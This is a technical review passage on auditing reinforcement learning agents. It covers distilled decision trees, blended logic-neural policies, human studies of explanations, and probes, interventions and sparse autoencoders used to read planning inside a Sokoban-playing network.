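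To stop the residual from duplicating the concepts, Zabounidis and colleagues removed the correlation between them, but uncorrelated variables can still depend on each other. If a number a takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often, its correlation with a² is zero, although a completely determines a². Mahinpei and colleagues found that concepts remained predictable from one another's representations after a similar procedure. Zabounidis and colleagues also suggest that a larger residual makes a policy less interpretable, but did not measure this. The residual's size is a rough guide at best, since even one continuous number can carry a lot of information.

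BlendRL, which Shindo, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *BlendRL*, built for Atari games, has a side channel with a visible weight. A network that sees the pixels and a set of logic rules about objects each give a probability for every action, and the agent mixes them:

π(a) = β π_neural(a) + (1 − β) π_logic(a)

The weight β varies between 0 and 1 with the situation. Suppose the rules give "right" a probability of 0.9 and the network gives it 0.1. If β is 0.1, the agent goes right with a probability of 0.82, close to what the rules suggest. If β is 0.8, the probability is only 0.26. In general,

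|π(a) − π_logic(a)| = β |π_neural(a) − π_logic(a)| ≤ β

so an auditor who knows β also knows the largest possible error from reading the rules alone. A residual inside a network provides no such limit.

β tends to be high when mistakes do the most harm. In Kangaroo, readable blending rules shift control to the network when a monkey or a coconut is close, and to the logic rules when nothing is nearby, so an auditor can read how the agent reaches a ladder but not how it fights. Shindo and colleagues had withheld some facts from the language model that wrote the action rules, such as that the player can punch monkeys, to see whether the network would fill the gap. In Seaquest, the agent relied mostly on its rules early in training and increasingly on the network as it reached stages with more enemies.

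Shindo and colleagues provide gradient-based importance maps for the network's share of a decision, and these have the usual weaknesses of saliency maps. They also tested the agent in versions of the games without enemies or barrels, where it still scored points and an ordinary network scored none. Those versions remove most of the situations in which the network takes control, so the tests show little about how it behaves in danger.

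### When the tree is only a copy

A tree distilled from a network can replace the network or describe it. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) uses a tree to describe a network that still chooses the agent's actions, so wherever the two disagree, the explanation is wrong.

*Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (Farooq and Iqbal, 2026) measured these disagreements for simulated drones that search a grid for targets and message one another. With five drones, the trees chose the same action as the networks in 97.9 percent of 20,000 test states. An episode lasts up to 200 steps, so at that rate a single drone's tree and network would disagree about 200 × 0.021 = 4.2 times per full episode. If the disagreements were independent, the probability that the two would agree throughout a full episode would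 be 0.979²⁰⁰, or about 1.4 percent.

Farooq and Iqbal wanted to know whether safety properties that they had checked on the trees also held for the networks. If p̂ is the probability of an accident under the tree, ε the rate of disagreement and H the number of steps, the probability under the network is at most

p̂ + Hε

With their numbers, the second term alone is 4.2, which makes the limit useless because a probability can't exceed 1 anyway. The tree would have to agree with the network in 99.995 percent of states to keep that term below one percentage point.

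In simulation, the difference was much smaller. The probability of a collision was 0.3 percent for the trees and 0.2 percent for the networks. The drones found all the targets in 43.8 percent of episodes with the trees and 48.2 percent with the networks. The location of the disagreements explains the contrast, because 68 percent occurred where a drone had at least three neighbours in range and only 7 percent occurred within two cells of another drone.

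Even that 7 percent could be worrying, depending on how common near-collisions are. It amounts to 0.07 × 2.1 = 0.147 percent of all states. If near-collisions make up 10 percent of states, the tree is wrong in about 1.5 percent of them. If they make up only 1 percent, it is wrong in almost 15 percent of them. The overall agreement rate is 97.9 percent in both cases, so an auditor needs the agreement rate within the dangerous states.

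Small trees can lose far more. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2024) compares the rewards (higher is better) of networks, trees distilled from those networks, and trees trained directly with the paper's method, SYMPOL.

| Task | Network | Distilled tree, depth 5 | Distilled tree, depth 8 | Tree trained directly |
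|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 500 | 446 | 476 | 500 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 241 | −197 | −150 | −57 |
| Swinging up a pendulum | −191 | −1,251 | −854 | −323 |

If a network lands the spacecraft well and the tree distilled from it lands badly, the network isn't following the tree's rules. A tree that scores higher than the network can also be a poor match for it. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026), a distilled tree landed the spacecraft much better than the network it copied, so the tree didn't accurately describe the network.

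If the tree itself controls the agent, as in the SCoBots that play from their trees, the auditor is reading the policy that acts. Disagreement with the original network then affects only performance. SYMPOL trains the tree directly, without a separate policy network. A tree's branches normally block gradient-based training, because a small change to a threshold usually leaves the action unchanged. SYMPOL rounds each branch decision to yes or no when the agent acts, but ignores the rounding when it computes how to adjust the branches.

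Marton and colleagues show how an auditor can find a flaw in an agent by reading its decision tree. They trained a tree to cross a small grid with lava in a fixed place and the goal always in the top right corner. The tree solved the task, but its branches showed that it had not learned to look for the goal. Instead, it avoided lava and kept an empty square on its left, which made it follow the wall. The researchers expected it to fail if the layout changed, and it got stuck when they moved the goal and the lava. A new tree trained on varied layouts solved them.

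### Checking a built-in explanation

To test whether an explanation is sufficient in a game, an auditor has to change everything the explanation leaves out, in many combinations, because a single kind of change misses too much. The auditor also has to rerun the whole agent after each change. In a self-explaining graph network, for example, changing the rest of the graph but giving the classifier the original R would never change the answer, because the classifier receives only R. For BlendRL, the changes should include details that the rules ignore but the pixel network can detect, such as a monkey's colour.

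Editing a named quantity tests whether the policy uses it as its name suggests. If an agent's rule is to jump when an enemy is close, raising the value for "close" from 0.1 to 0.9 should make the agent more likely to jump. Raising it from 0.93 to 0.97 should hardly matter, and if it changes the action, the decimals may contain leaked information. Developers who can retrain a model can also shuffle the concept labels among the training images, as *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) does, so that the labels no longer describe the images. A model that depends on the concepts' meanings should then do no better than chance, which is 10 percent for ten classes. One existing model with continuous concept values leaked strongly in the paper's tests.

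*Prism* (2026) tests a Go-playing agent that assigns one of a set of learned concepts to each position. The researchers replaced the assigned concept with five alternatives in each of 500 positions and counted how often the move changed. They also replaced the agent's moves with random ones whenever a particular concept was active. For one concept, active in 15.4 percent of positions, this cut the win rate from 100 to 51.8 percent. The second test shows that the moves in those positions matter, but it doesn't show what the concept means, because random moves at important moments would hurt any player.

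The remaining check is to write down what the explanation predicts and compare it with what the agent does. *xSRL* (2024) did this for graph explanations, over about 2,000 steps for several agents. The best explanation predicted 63.4 percent of an agent's actions. An overall rate like this should come with separate rates for rare and dangerous situations, and a small sample of those is not enough. If a tester examines n independent situations and finds no disagreement, the true rate of disagreement could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95 percent confidence. Showing that a tree and a network disagree in less than 1 percent of near-collisions would therefore take about 300 near-collisions with no disagreement.

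## Whether people can use the explanations

A decision tree can describe a policy exactly and still be too long or obscure for an auditor to learn much from. Researchers who test explanations on people measure whether participants can predict the agent's next action, whether they can find a fault in the agent, and whether they like the explanation or trust the agent.

The purpose of an audit is to find faults, so explanations should be tested on whether they help people find them. Testing whether people can predict the agent's actions is also useful, but only if the test includes situations unlike normal play, such as CoinRun levels with the coin moved away from the wall. Asking people to rate explanations is the easiest test to run but the least informative, because people can like an explanation that doesn't help them.

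### Liking an explanation and benefiting from it

*Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) shows how ratings can mislead. Participants gave an agent feedback, saw how its behaviour had changed, and decided whether to delegate to it or act themselves. One group saw the change on the game board they had given feedback on, another on a board chosen to bring out the contrast, and a third on a random board. Their average satisfaction ratings were 4.98, 4.90 and 4.61 respectively, with no significant differences. The same-board group rated the explanations significantly higher than the contrast group did (5.06 against 4.55) for helping them see how their feedback had changed the agent.

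The contrast group nevertheless delegated most often and ended up with the best agents. It was also the only group in which the agents people chose were significantly better than the ones they didn't choose. Ratings alone would have favoured the same-board explanations.

*CausalXRL* (2026) concludes from ratings that its causal diagrams inspired strong trust. Participants gave an average of 4.75 to the statement that the explanations were consistent with the agents' strategies. The lowest of the six averages, 4.00, was for the statement that they could anticipate the agents' next moves. Anticipating moves is closer to what an auditor has to do, but the rating measures only how well participants thought they could do it.

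A better study design measures how many questions participants answer correctly as well as how they rate the explanations. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), each participant answered prediction questions about a search-and-rescue team, once with the paper's explanations and once with a simpler baseline. The researchers scored the answers separately from the ratings, so they could have detected an explanation that people liked but could not use.

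### Four Pong policies at a glance

*Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024) compares several kinds of readable policy. The paper's own method, INTERPRETER, distils a network into a decision tree and prints the tree as a short Python program. A branch can test the difference between two quantities, such as the heights of the paddle and the ball, so comparing them takes only one line.

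Nineteen machine learning practitioners rated four policies for Pong: INSIGHT's equations, a SCoBot's if-then rules, nine weighted rules from NUDGE, and the Python program. They scored each policy from 0 to 10 on how well they could tell which inputs mattered, how well they could follow how it used each input, how much they trusted it, and how easily they could correct it. The Python program came first and NUDGE second.

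This result supports a fairly narrow conclusion, because participants were told they did not have to read the policies carefully and were not asked what a policy would do. The SCoBot's rules filled two dense panels, while the program had only six if-conditions, so participants may have preferred the program for its brevity rather than its format. The study also did not include a flat network with a saliency map for comparison, so it cannot show that any of the four is easier to audit than an ordinary agent.

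The program also contained the known Pong shortcut, since one of its six conditions used the height of the opponent's paddle to choose between up and down. The form described trust as being able to check that the policy chooses the correct action for the correct reasons, but labelled the top of the scale "I fully trust". A participant who spotted the shortcut could have given a high score because they were able to check the policy, or a low score because of what they found. Asking participants which objects affect the paddle's movement would have tested whether they could find the shortcut.

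### Following a tree without understanding it

Two related studies asked people to work out which action a decision tree would choose. In *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, 30 people with training in reinforcement learning received a tree distilled from a Ms. Pac-Man agent, along with several game states. *ReShap* describes the same task with 50 participants and four states. Both studies measured accuracy, response time and trust on a five-point scale.

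The task tests simulatability, or whether a person can work out a policy's action by hand. In one question, feature 12 is 6,892.5, feature 4 is 765.0 and feature 2 is 6,187.5. The reader compares them, in that order, with the SILVER tree's thresholds of 14,173.3, 2,304.7 and 6,694.6, and goes left when a value is at most its threshold. All three values are below their thresholds, so the reader goes left three times and reaches action 7.

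People can follow the tree correctly just by comparing numbers, without learning anything about the agent. A convolutional network produces the features, and nobody knows whether feature 12 represents a ghost, a pellet or a mixture of several things. High accuracy would show that people can follow the tree, but not that they could notice an agent ignoring the ghosts.

The question comes from *ReShap*, but the thresholds in it come from the earlier study. *ReShap*'s own example tests features 13, 7 and 11 against the much smaller thresholds 0.81, 1.97 and 20.08, so its questions seem to be about the earlier study's tree. *ReShap* also cuts its printed trees to a depth of three to keep them legible, but its performance figures come from the full trees. Even if people answered every question about a printed tree correctly, that would not show that they could follow the full tree.

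ReShap includes a spacecraft-landing task where the same kind of tree is much more informative, because the inputs are physical quantities. One path fires the main engine if the vertical velocity is at most −0.05, the angular velocity is at most 0.02, and the vertical velocity is at most −0.1. A reader can see that the lander is falling and judge whether firing the engine makes sense. The Ms. Pac-Man path is equally long but doesn't give an auditor anything to question. The participants saw only the Ms. Pac-Man tree.

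An explanation that uses named quantities can still be hard to understand. Kohler and colleagues used INTERPRETER to distil a human expert's rule for fertilizing maize in a simulator into a program. The expert applies 27 units of fertilizer 39 days after sowing, 35 units at 45 days and 54 units at 80 days. The program reproduced every action, but its conditions test differences such as nitrogen minus grain weight, and it chooses between the two larger doses by comparing nitrogen with biomass. An agricultural expert found the important quantities sensible, though.

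Someone reading the program would nevertheless conclude that the expert looks at the plants, when the expert follows a calendar. The two presumably agree because the simulated maize grows on a regular schedule. If a crop grew unusually slowly, the program might give the wrong dose on day 80. The true rule is rarely known, but it is known here, and the case shows that a readable copy with perfect agreement and an expert's approval can still give the wrong reason.

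None of these studies compares a readable policy with a flat network on the same auditing task. The closest evidence on finding faults is the study in which viewers used saliency maps to spot a planted cue, but it involved only flat networks. Researchers could test the question directly by planting the same shortcut in two agents, giving one group of people a saliency map and another a readable policy, and counting how many in each group could name the shortcut and predict what happens when it stops working.

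### Measuring readability without people

*Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) replaces human participants with two computer measurements because user studies are expensive. It uses the time a policy takes to compute an action as a proxy for the effort of working out one decision by hand, and the policy's size in bytes as a proxy for the effort of reading all of it. A large decision tree can be quick to use but slow to read, because each decision follows only one path through it.

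These measurements are of little use unless every policy is in the same format. In the 2024 experiments, a 64-node tree for Pong took about 204 microseconds per action in a standard software library and about 10 microseconds as a plain Python program, although a person would find the two equally hard to follow. Kohler and colleagues therefore "unfold" each policy into simple Python steps, writing out every multiplication and comparison in order.

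Researchers distilled expert networks into about 40,000 small policies, including linear formulas, decision trees, trees that test differences, and very small neural networks. Trees were easier to simulate than networks when measured by time, but a network could be more readable than a tree with a similar number of parameters when measured by size. The ranking depends on whether the auditor wants to check one decision or read the entire policy.

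In the landing task, policies could become simpler up to a point without losing reward. The best compromise between simplicity and reward was a small neural network in that task and a tree in Pong. Kohler and colleagues write that Pong requires a minimum level of interpretability, but this can apply only to the distilled copies, since the expert network also met their threshold for solving the game. None of the copies solved Seaquest, which has 180 input quantities to Pong's 20. A larger tree or better training might still succeed, since the largest trees had 128 nodes in the paper's count and there were only about 400 policies for all the Atari games.

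Kohler and colleagues also tested whether software could prove properties of the policies. An auditor might ask, for example, whether the lander ever pushes itself downwards when it is near the ground. For 500 randomly generated questions per environment, proofs took much less time for smaller networks. The test covered only small neural networks, so it doesn't show whether trees are easier to verify than networks. Kohler and colleagues left trees out because they need different verification software, so the times would not be comparable. They object for the same reason to an earlier comparison by Bastani and colleagues, in which verification was much faster for a tree than for a network.

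Neither computing time nor size reflects whether a policy's terms mean anything to a reader. If someone replaced every name in a landing policy with labels like "feature 1" and "feature 2", the computing time would stay the same and the size would hardly change, but an auditor would lose most of what makes the policy readable. Time and size can rule out policies that are too long to read, but they cannot show that a short policy makes sense to anyone.

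### How quickly the reading adds up

Even a perfect list of objects becomes hard to use when an agent considers all the relations between them. With n objects there are

n(n − 1)/2

pairs, which is 10 pairs for 5 objects, 190 for 20 and 1,225 for 50. If the agent computes both a horizontal and a vertical distance for each pair, the auditor has twice as many numbers to consider. Messages in a graph network also have a direction, so 50 objects can send 2,450 of them in a single round.

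Trees grow even faster. A tree in which every path has d tests has 2ᵈ leaves, which are the end points that specify an action. The last column is based on the assumption that an auditor would need ten seconds to check each leaf.

| Tests on each path | Leaves | Time to read the whole tree |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 1 minute 20 seconds |
| 5 | 32 | 5 minutes 20 seconds |
| 8 | 256 | 43 minutes |
| 10 | 1,024 | 2 hours 51 minutes |

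People can still manage ten tests for a single decision, which is why they can find a tree easy to follow but be unable to say what it does overall.

The number of pairs is a problem for INTERPRETER before it builds a tree. Its object list for Seaquest has 172 numbers, which gives 14,706 possible differences. In games with lists this long, the computer ran out of memory. Kohler and colleagues therefore removed every number that never changes, which leaves 54 numbers and 1,431 differences in Seaquest. In Kangaroo, this step removes the positions of the ladders, so the program cannot react if a ladder moves, and its text contains no warning about this for the auditor.

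With so many differences between quantities available, some of the chosen ones make little sense. Kohler and colleagues argue that differences remain easy to understand because they represent, for instance, a distance along one axis. But their Seaquest program tests a shark's height minus a submarine's previous horizontal position, which has no obvious meaning even though both quantities have clear names.

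### Cutting a tree down

Pruning removes branches from a finished tree. The safest kind merges two neighbouring leaves that choose the same action, which makes the tree shorter without changing its behaviour. Further pruning removes branches that do affect its behaviour.

*Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* presents a method that counts how often the agent visits each node and removes the least visited ones in batches. It reruns the agent after each cut, and if the reward has fallen too far, it restores the batch and tries removing smaller parts of it. Each step may lower the reward slightly from the previous step, down to a fixed minimum. The table shows selected steps for a landing task with continuously adjustable engines, which counts as solved at an average reward of 200.

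| Leaves | Average reward | Spread | Share of the original network's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 | ±95.5 | 89.8% |
| 654 | 219.0 | ±125.5 | 83.2% |
| 126 | 163.5 | ±149.8 | 62.1% |
| 121 | 136.8 | ±157.8 | 51.9% |
| 32 | 206.4 | ±91.0 | 78.4% |
| 29 | 185.3 | ±130.5 | 70.4% |

Removing the first 370 leaves reduced performance fairly little. The tree with 32 leaves then did better than the one with 126, so a larger tree is not always better. By the ten-second estimate, pruning reduced the reading time from almost three hours to about five minutes, and the average reward remained above 200. For balancing a pole on a cart, six leaves were enough to maintain performance. In most of the tasks, the reward fell sharply once pruning passed a certain point, so an auditor cannot assume that a tree for a harder task can be pruned this much.

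The record of cuts is useful in itself because the auditor can see which branches lower the reward when removed, and read those carefully.

But a rarely visited branch may be the agent's only response to an emergency. Suppose an emergency occurs in one episode out of 1,000, and the developer tests each cut on 100 episodes. There is about a 90 percent chance (0.999¹⁰⁰) that none of them includes the emergency, so the developer would probably cut the branch. If the pruned tree controls the agent, the agent loses its emergency response. If the tree only describes the original network, the agent keeps the response, but the auditor will not learn about it from the tree.

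### Editing a policy

An auditor who suspects a fault in a readable policy can also test the suspicion without reading every line, by changing the policy, predicting what should happen, and running it. The earlier repair of a SCoBot in Pong involved removing the opponent from the object list and retraining the agent. Kohler and colleagues repaired an INTERPRETER program without retraining, by replacing the opponent's height with the ball's height in its one faulty condition. The edited program played ordinary Pong as well as before and no longer lost performance when the opponent became lazy. If the opponent's height had served some other purpose, the edit would probably have made the agent worse in the ordinary game.

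In Seaquest, the player is supposed to rescue divers, but the game gives points for shooting enemies and none for collecting a diver, so the agent seldom brought divers to the surface. Kohler and colleagues added a rule at the top of the program that sends the submarine up when a certain diver is present. The agent then saved at least one diver in 98.5 percent of cases, up from 18.6 percent.

Because that rule comes before all the others, the submarine goes up even if a shark is directly above it. The rescue rate doesn't show how often this happens, so an auditor would also want to compare the number of lives lost before and after the edit. An auditor can easily predict this side effect by reading the program, whereas a similar correction to a flat network would be much harder to examine in advance.

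These edits show what people can do once they know what the problem is. The researchers had learned about both problems from earlier work, and the 19 participants rated how easily they could correct each policy but did not try to correct one.

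## Reading a flat network from the inside

Designers who compare their object-centric agents with flat networks usually explain the flat networks with saliency maps, which favours their own agents. Researchers now have stronger methods. They read a network's activations, the numbers its units output while it runs, and change them to see whether the behaviour changes. Three studies of one kind of network, which plays the puzzle game Sokoban, show how much researchers can learn this way about an agent that wasn't designed to be interpretable.

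### Probes and interventions

A linear probe tests whether a particular fact can be read from a network's activations:

1. The researcher chooses a concept with a few possible values, such as the direction in which the next box will leave a certain square.
2. The agent plays, and the researcher records its activations g together with the correct value.
3. A linear classifier learns a vector wₖ for each value k, computes the score lₖ = wₖ · g, and predicts the value with the highest score. The agent's network stays frozen.
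4. The researcher tests the classifier on new episodes.

High accuracy can be misleading. If one value is very common, a probe can do well by always guessing it. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) corrects for this with

recovery = (acc − maj) / (1 − maj)

where acc is the probe's accuracy and maj is the accuracy of always guessing the commonest value. A probe that is right 90 percent of the time has a recovery of only 0.5 if guessing would be right 80 percent of the time. A probe may also work out the answer for itself, so researchers keep probes small and compare them with probes that see only the raw observation.

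Even a good probe shows only that the information is present, and the layers that choose the action may ignore it. To test whether the network uses the information, researchers keep the input the same, change the activations so that the probe reads a different value, and see how the network's behaviour changes, if at all. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) gives the example of Othello-GPT, a network that predicts moves in the board game Othello. Probes could recover the board from its activations. When researchers edited the activations so that the probe read a board with one square changed, the predicted moves shifted towards moves that were legal on the altered board. Since the input was the same, the edit must have caused the shift.

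However, any large enough disturbance might change an action, so *When Does Reward Teach State?* compares each edit with an equally large edit in a random direction.

Information can be easy to read from a network and still have little effect on what it does. In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026), the middle layers of a language model trained by reinforcement learning on a board game held perfectly readable information about the turn, but this did not by itself drive the move. However, a failed edit is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the network may spread the relevant information over several layers. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) suggests this explanation after finding that edits to single layers did not easily steer an agent on a grid.

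### Plans in a Sokoban agent

In Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player cannot pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The network, called DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM), has three layers with memory and runs through all of them three times before each move. Each pass through the layers is called a tick. The network has no built-in search procedure or model of the game.

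Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether the agent had nevertheless learned to plan. They guessed that a planning agent would record, for every square, the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the next box will be pushed off it. Each can take five values, the four directions and "never". The correct values come from watching the rest of the episode.

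Each layer stores 32 numbers for every square of the board. The probe for a square received only those 32 numbers, so it needed 32 × 5 = 160 weights. It did far better than a probe that saw the raw board, and adding the numbers from the eight surrounding squares hardly helped. When the researchers made the agent wait for five steps before its first move, the decoded plan became more accurate during the wait.

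For the interventions, Bush and colleagues added a probe's vector to the activations at a square:

g′ = g + wₖ

They built levels with a short route and a long one. To steer the agent onto the long route, they added the vector for "never" along the short route and the vector for the desired direction at the start of the long one. An intervention succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. They used 200 levels to test the agent's route and 200 to test a box's route, making each set by rotating and reflecting 25 designs.

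| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, trained probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random probe | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, trained probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random probe | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The trained probes clearly did better, but random vectors often worked too, presumably because disturbing the short route can be enough to make the agent avoid it. The random vectors' success rate varied widely, with a standard deviation of up to 38 percentage points, so an auditor who tried only one could easily get a misleading baseline.

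### Weaker effects on harder levels

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own DRC and tested it on difficult levels from a standard collection. Their probe for box directions predicted at least 90 percent of box moves 50 steps before they happened.

They also used a more precise edit. If p is the probe's vector for a direction and h the activations, they made the smallest change that raises the score p · h to a chosen level α:

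h′ = h + p · max(0, α − p · h) / ‖p‖²

For example, let p = (3, 4), h = (1, 0) and α = 13. The score is 3, so it has to rise by 10. The edit adds (3, 4) × 10/25 = (1.2, 1.6), which gives h′ = (2.2, 1.6) and a score of 13. The researchers also set the scores of the competing directions to zero.

The table compares how well each probe predicted with how often an edit changed the agent's action as intended.

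| Probe | Prediction (F1) | Average effect | Best-case effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of box moves | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of agent moves | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Which box moves next | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Which target is filled next | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The interventions show that only the network's record of box directions has a strong effect. The probes alone might have suggested that the network uses its record of the next box almost as much. The best-case column is generous because it counts a success if any of three alternative directions works. Taufeeque and colleagues introduced it because edits often fail when they would obviously trap a box.

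Taufeeque and colleagues found that the agent's direction had a weak effect, while Bush and colleagues reported success rates of over 90 percent under different conditions. In Bush and colleagues' levels, the agent was walking towards the boxes, both routes led to a solution, and the edits covered many squares. Taufeeque and colleagues edited only the current square, at ordinary moments when the agent might be pushing a box. The same kind of representation can therefore appear decisive or almost irrelevant, depending on the situations tested.

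The probes also helped explain why the agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although every step reduces its reward. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the decoded plan improved faster during these circles than at comparable moments elsewhere (its F1 score rose by 0.96 points per step, compared with 0.60). Forcing the agent to wait for six steps at the start removed about 75 percent of the early circles. Most of the circling apparently gives the network extra ticks to complete its plan, though an auditor watching the game would probably have taken it for a fault.

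### How the network builds its plan

Each layer stores 32 numbers for every square of the board, and a channel is one of those numbers taken across all the squares. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) inspected all 96 channels by hand and found that 59 of them, which they call path channels, directly represent future moves. For instance, one is active wherever a box will be pushed down.

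When the researchers erased what the path channels had stored from earlier steps, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6 percent. Erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5 percent, while erasing the same number of randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3 percent. Editing channels directly also worked better than editing along a probe's vector. By the best-case measure, direct edits scored 86.3 percent for box moves and 53.2 percent for agent moves, compared with 82.5 and 20.7 percent for probe edits. The researchers attribute the difference to probes also giving weight to channels that are merely correlated with the plan.

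They then examined the kernels, the small tables of weights that compute a square's new value from the squares around it. The network builds a plan roughly as follows:

1. Some kernels detect boxes and targets in the image and start short pieces of path next to them.
2. Other kernels extend each piece by one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. They extend straight paths more strongly than turns.
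3. Walls produce negative values, which spread back along a blocked path and erase it.
4. If two directions compete for a square, each suppresses the other until the stronger one wins.

Several interventions support this account. When the researchers removed the connections between the channels for "down" and "right", two equally good routes both stayed active. When they made the negative values at a wall positive, the network planned a route straight through it. Across 512 levels, the second edit stopped the erasure in 85.1 percent of cases in channels for distant moves, but in 48.9 percent in channels for imminent ones.

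The account also led to the surprising prediction that the agent should prefer whichever route connects first, or more strongly, even if it is longer and each step reduces the agent's reward. To test this, the researchers entered two partial routes into the network's memory, 13 and 7 squares long, each two squares short of the target. The agent took the longer one. When the longer route needed one more square than the shorter one to reach the target, the agent took the shorter. In ordinary play the shorter route usually connects first, so a preference for short routes and a preference for the first to connect look the same, much as "go to the coin" and "go right" do in CoinRun. Here the researchers found the difference by reading the weights and then designed a test for it.

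### How flat is this network?

The DRC counts as flat because it has no slots or list of boxes, though it keeps the layout of the board through its three main layers. Each box fills exactly one square, so an analyst can look at the numbers for that square to see what the network has stored about the box. This gives much of what slots are meant to provide, without having to find out which slot holds which object. But many channels are shifted by a square or two, and Taufeeque and colleagues had to estimate the shifts to line the channels up with the board.

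Standard Atari networks shrink the picture and then mix all positions in a fully connected layer. *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) intervened on such a layer in Pong agents, some of which used random, untrained filters to process the picture. Only a few neurons were active, and in one case only one was. Removing the active neurons always lowered the score to −21, the worst possible. The agents therefore need these neurons, but the test does not show whether the neurons follow the ball or the opponent's paddle, which an auditor would need to know to find the Pong shortcut.

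Evidence from other agents doesn't settle how much the grid matters, because their networks all process a grid of squares. Taufeeque and colleagues also decoded box directions from a ResNet, a network without memory between steps, with an F1 score of 84.5. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a ResNet and in a DRC that plays a small version of Pac-Man.

### Compared with reading a decision tree

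A probe can find only what a researcher thought to look for, while a decision tree displays the conditions it tests even if the reader didn't expect them. Bush and colleagues could make a good guess about what to look for because Sokoban's rules are local, meaning that what happens on a square depends on its neighbours. Guessing is harder in a game with a shortcut that researchers don't know about.

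In Pong, an auditor might probe for the height of the ball. The opponent's paddle follows the ball almost exactly, so the probe would succeed even on an agent that tracks only that paddle. Editing the activations along the probe's direction would probably change that agent's moves too. The intervention would correctly show that the direction matters, but the auditor would have labeled it as the ball's height when it represents the paddle's. To avoid this mistake, the auditor needs recordings from a game in which the ball and the opponent's paddle move separately, such as the version with a lazy opponent.

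An auditor who reads a whole tree can also see what the action cannot depend on, whereas interventions on the DRC can show that a channel matters but not that nothing else does. Taufeeque and colleagues could not label 21 of the 96 channels. They also cannot explain how the agent decides to leave one box and move another, or why a slight change to an obstacle sometimes makes it choose a different plan. These unexplained choices are a serious gap for an auditor who wants to predict behaviour in new levels. The analysts did have a harder job, because the network plans dozens of moves ahead, while the readable Atari trees mostly react to where objects are now.

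Much of this analysis carried over to retrained copies. An automatic method found between 28 and 36 planning channels in each of four more DRCs with different random starting points, and their extension kernels looked similar. On the hand-labelled network, the method identified box and agent channels with an F1 score of 73.7 percent. The checks on the new copies covered predictions and weights but not interventions. It is unknown whether a transformer would learn the same procedure.

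This effort may soon matter less, because AI agents can do some of it. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) asked a team of AI agents whether a trained DRC plans, and gave them no web access or human help. On average, the agents' reports recovered 75.8 percent of 11 findings from the study by Bush and colleagues. The agents did better at probing than at interventions, and missed that the network plans from both ends. That 2025 study may have been in the models' training data, although other systems built on the same models recovered at most 19.2 percent. The agents were also given the right question, which an auditor looking for an unknown fault would not have.

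### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders are meant to remove the need to guess concepts beforehand. Networks often store more quantities than they have units, so each unit helps represent several. As *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) explains, an encoder converts the activations x into a longer code f(x) that is almost all zeros, and a decoder rebuilds x from the code. Each number in the code is called a feature. Training makes the rebuilt activations as close as possible to the originals while keeping the code sparse. People then look at when each feature is active and try to name it.

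The method brought no gain on the DRC. Taufeeque and colleagues found that every interpretable feature already existed as a single channel, and that the features for agent moves scored on average 5.9 F1 points lower than the channels.

*Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (Tan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports better matches for a small transformer that sorts shapes into buckets according to a hidden rule. Features that were at least 80 percent precise covered every decision to use a given bucket and 78.5 percent of the decisions to pick a given shape. But the chosen bucket is part of the agent's action, and the autoencoder was trained partly to predict the agent's action scores, so features that match the bucket may just repeat the output. Tan and colleagues do not report switching any feature off to see whether the agent's behaviour changes.

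Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, did run such tests, on two robot policies that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. These policies learn mainly from demonstrations, but the method would work in the same way on a reinforcement learning agent. To change a feature, the researchers edited the code z to z′ and added only the difference to the original activations:

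h′ = h + Dec(z′) − Dec(z)

where Dec is the decoder. Whatever the autoencoder failed to capture therefore stays in place. They ranked features by how sharply their activity changed at key moments, such as a grasp, and set the top few to zero one at a time. The table gives average success rates for one layer in each part they studied. π₀.₅ has a backbone that processes images and text, and an "action expert" that produces the movements.

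| Condition | OpenVLA | π₀.₅ backbone | π₀.₅ action expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 68.0% | 96.8% | 96.4% |
| Activations replaced by rebuilt ones | 34.8% | 97.8% | 95.8% |
| Top-ranked feature set to zero | 48.8% | 94.2% | 0.0% |
| Random feature set to zero | 68.7% | 95.8% | 88.3% |

In an earlier layer of OpenVLA, the autoencoder reproduced 99.9 percent of the variation in the activations, but the robot failed every task when it had to use the reconstructed activations. An auditor who studied the autoencoder's features would have missed details that the policy needs.

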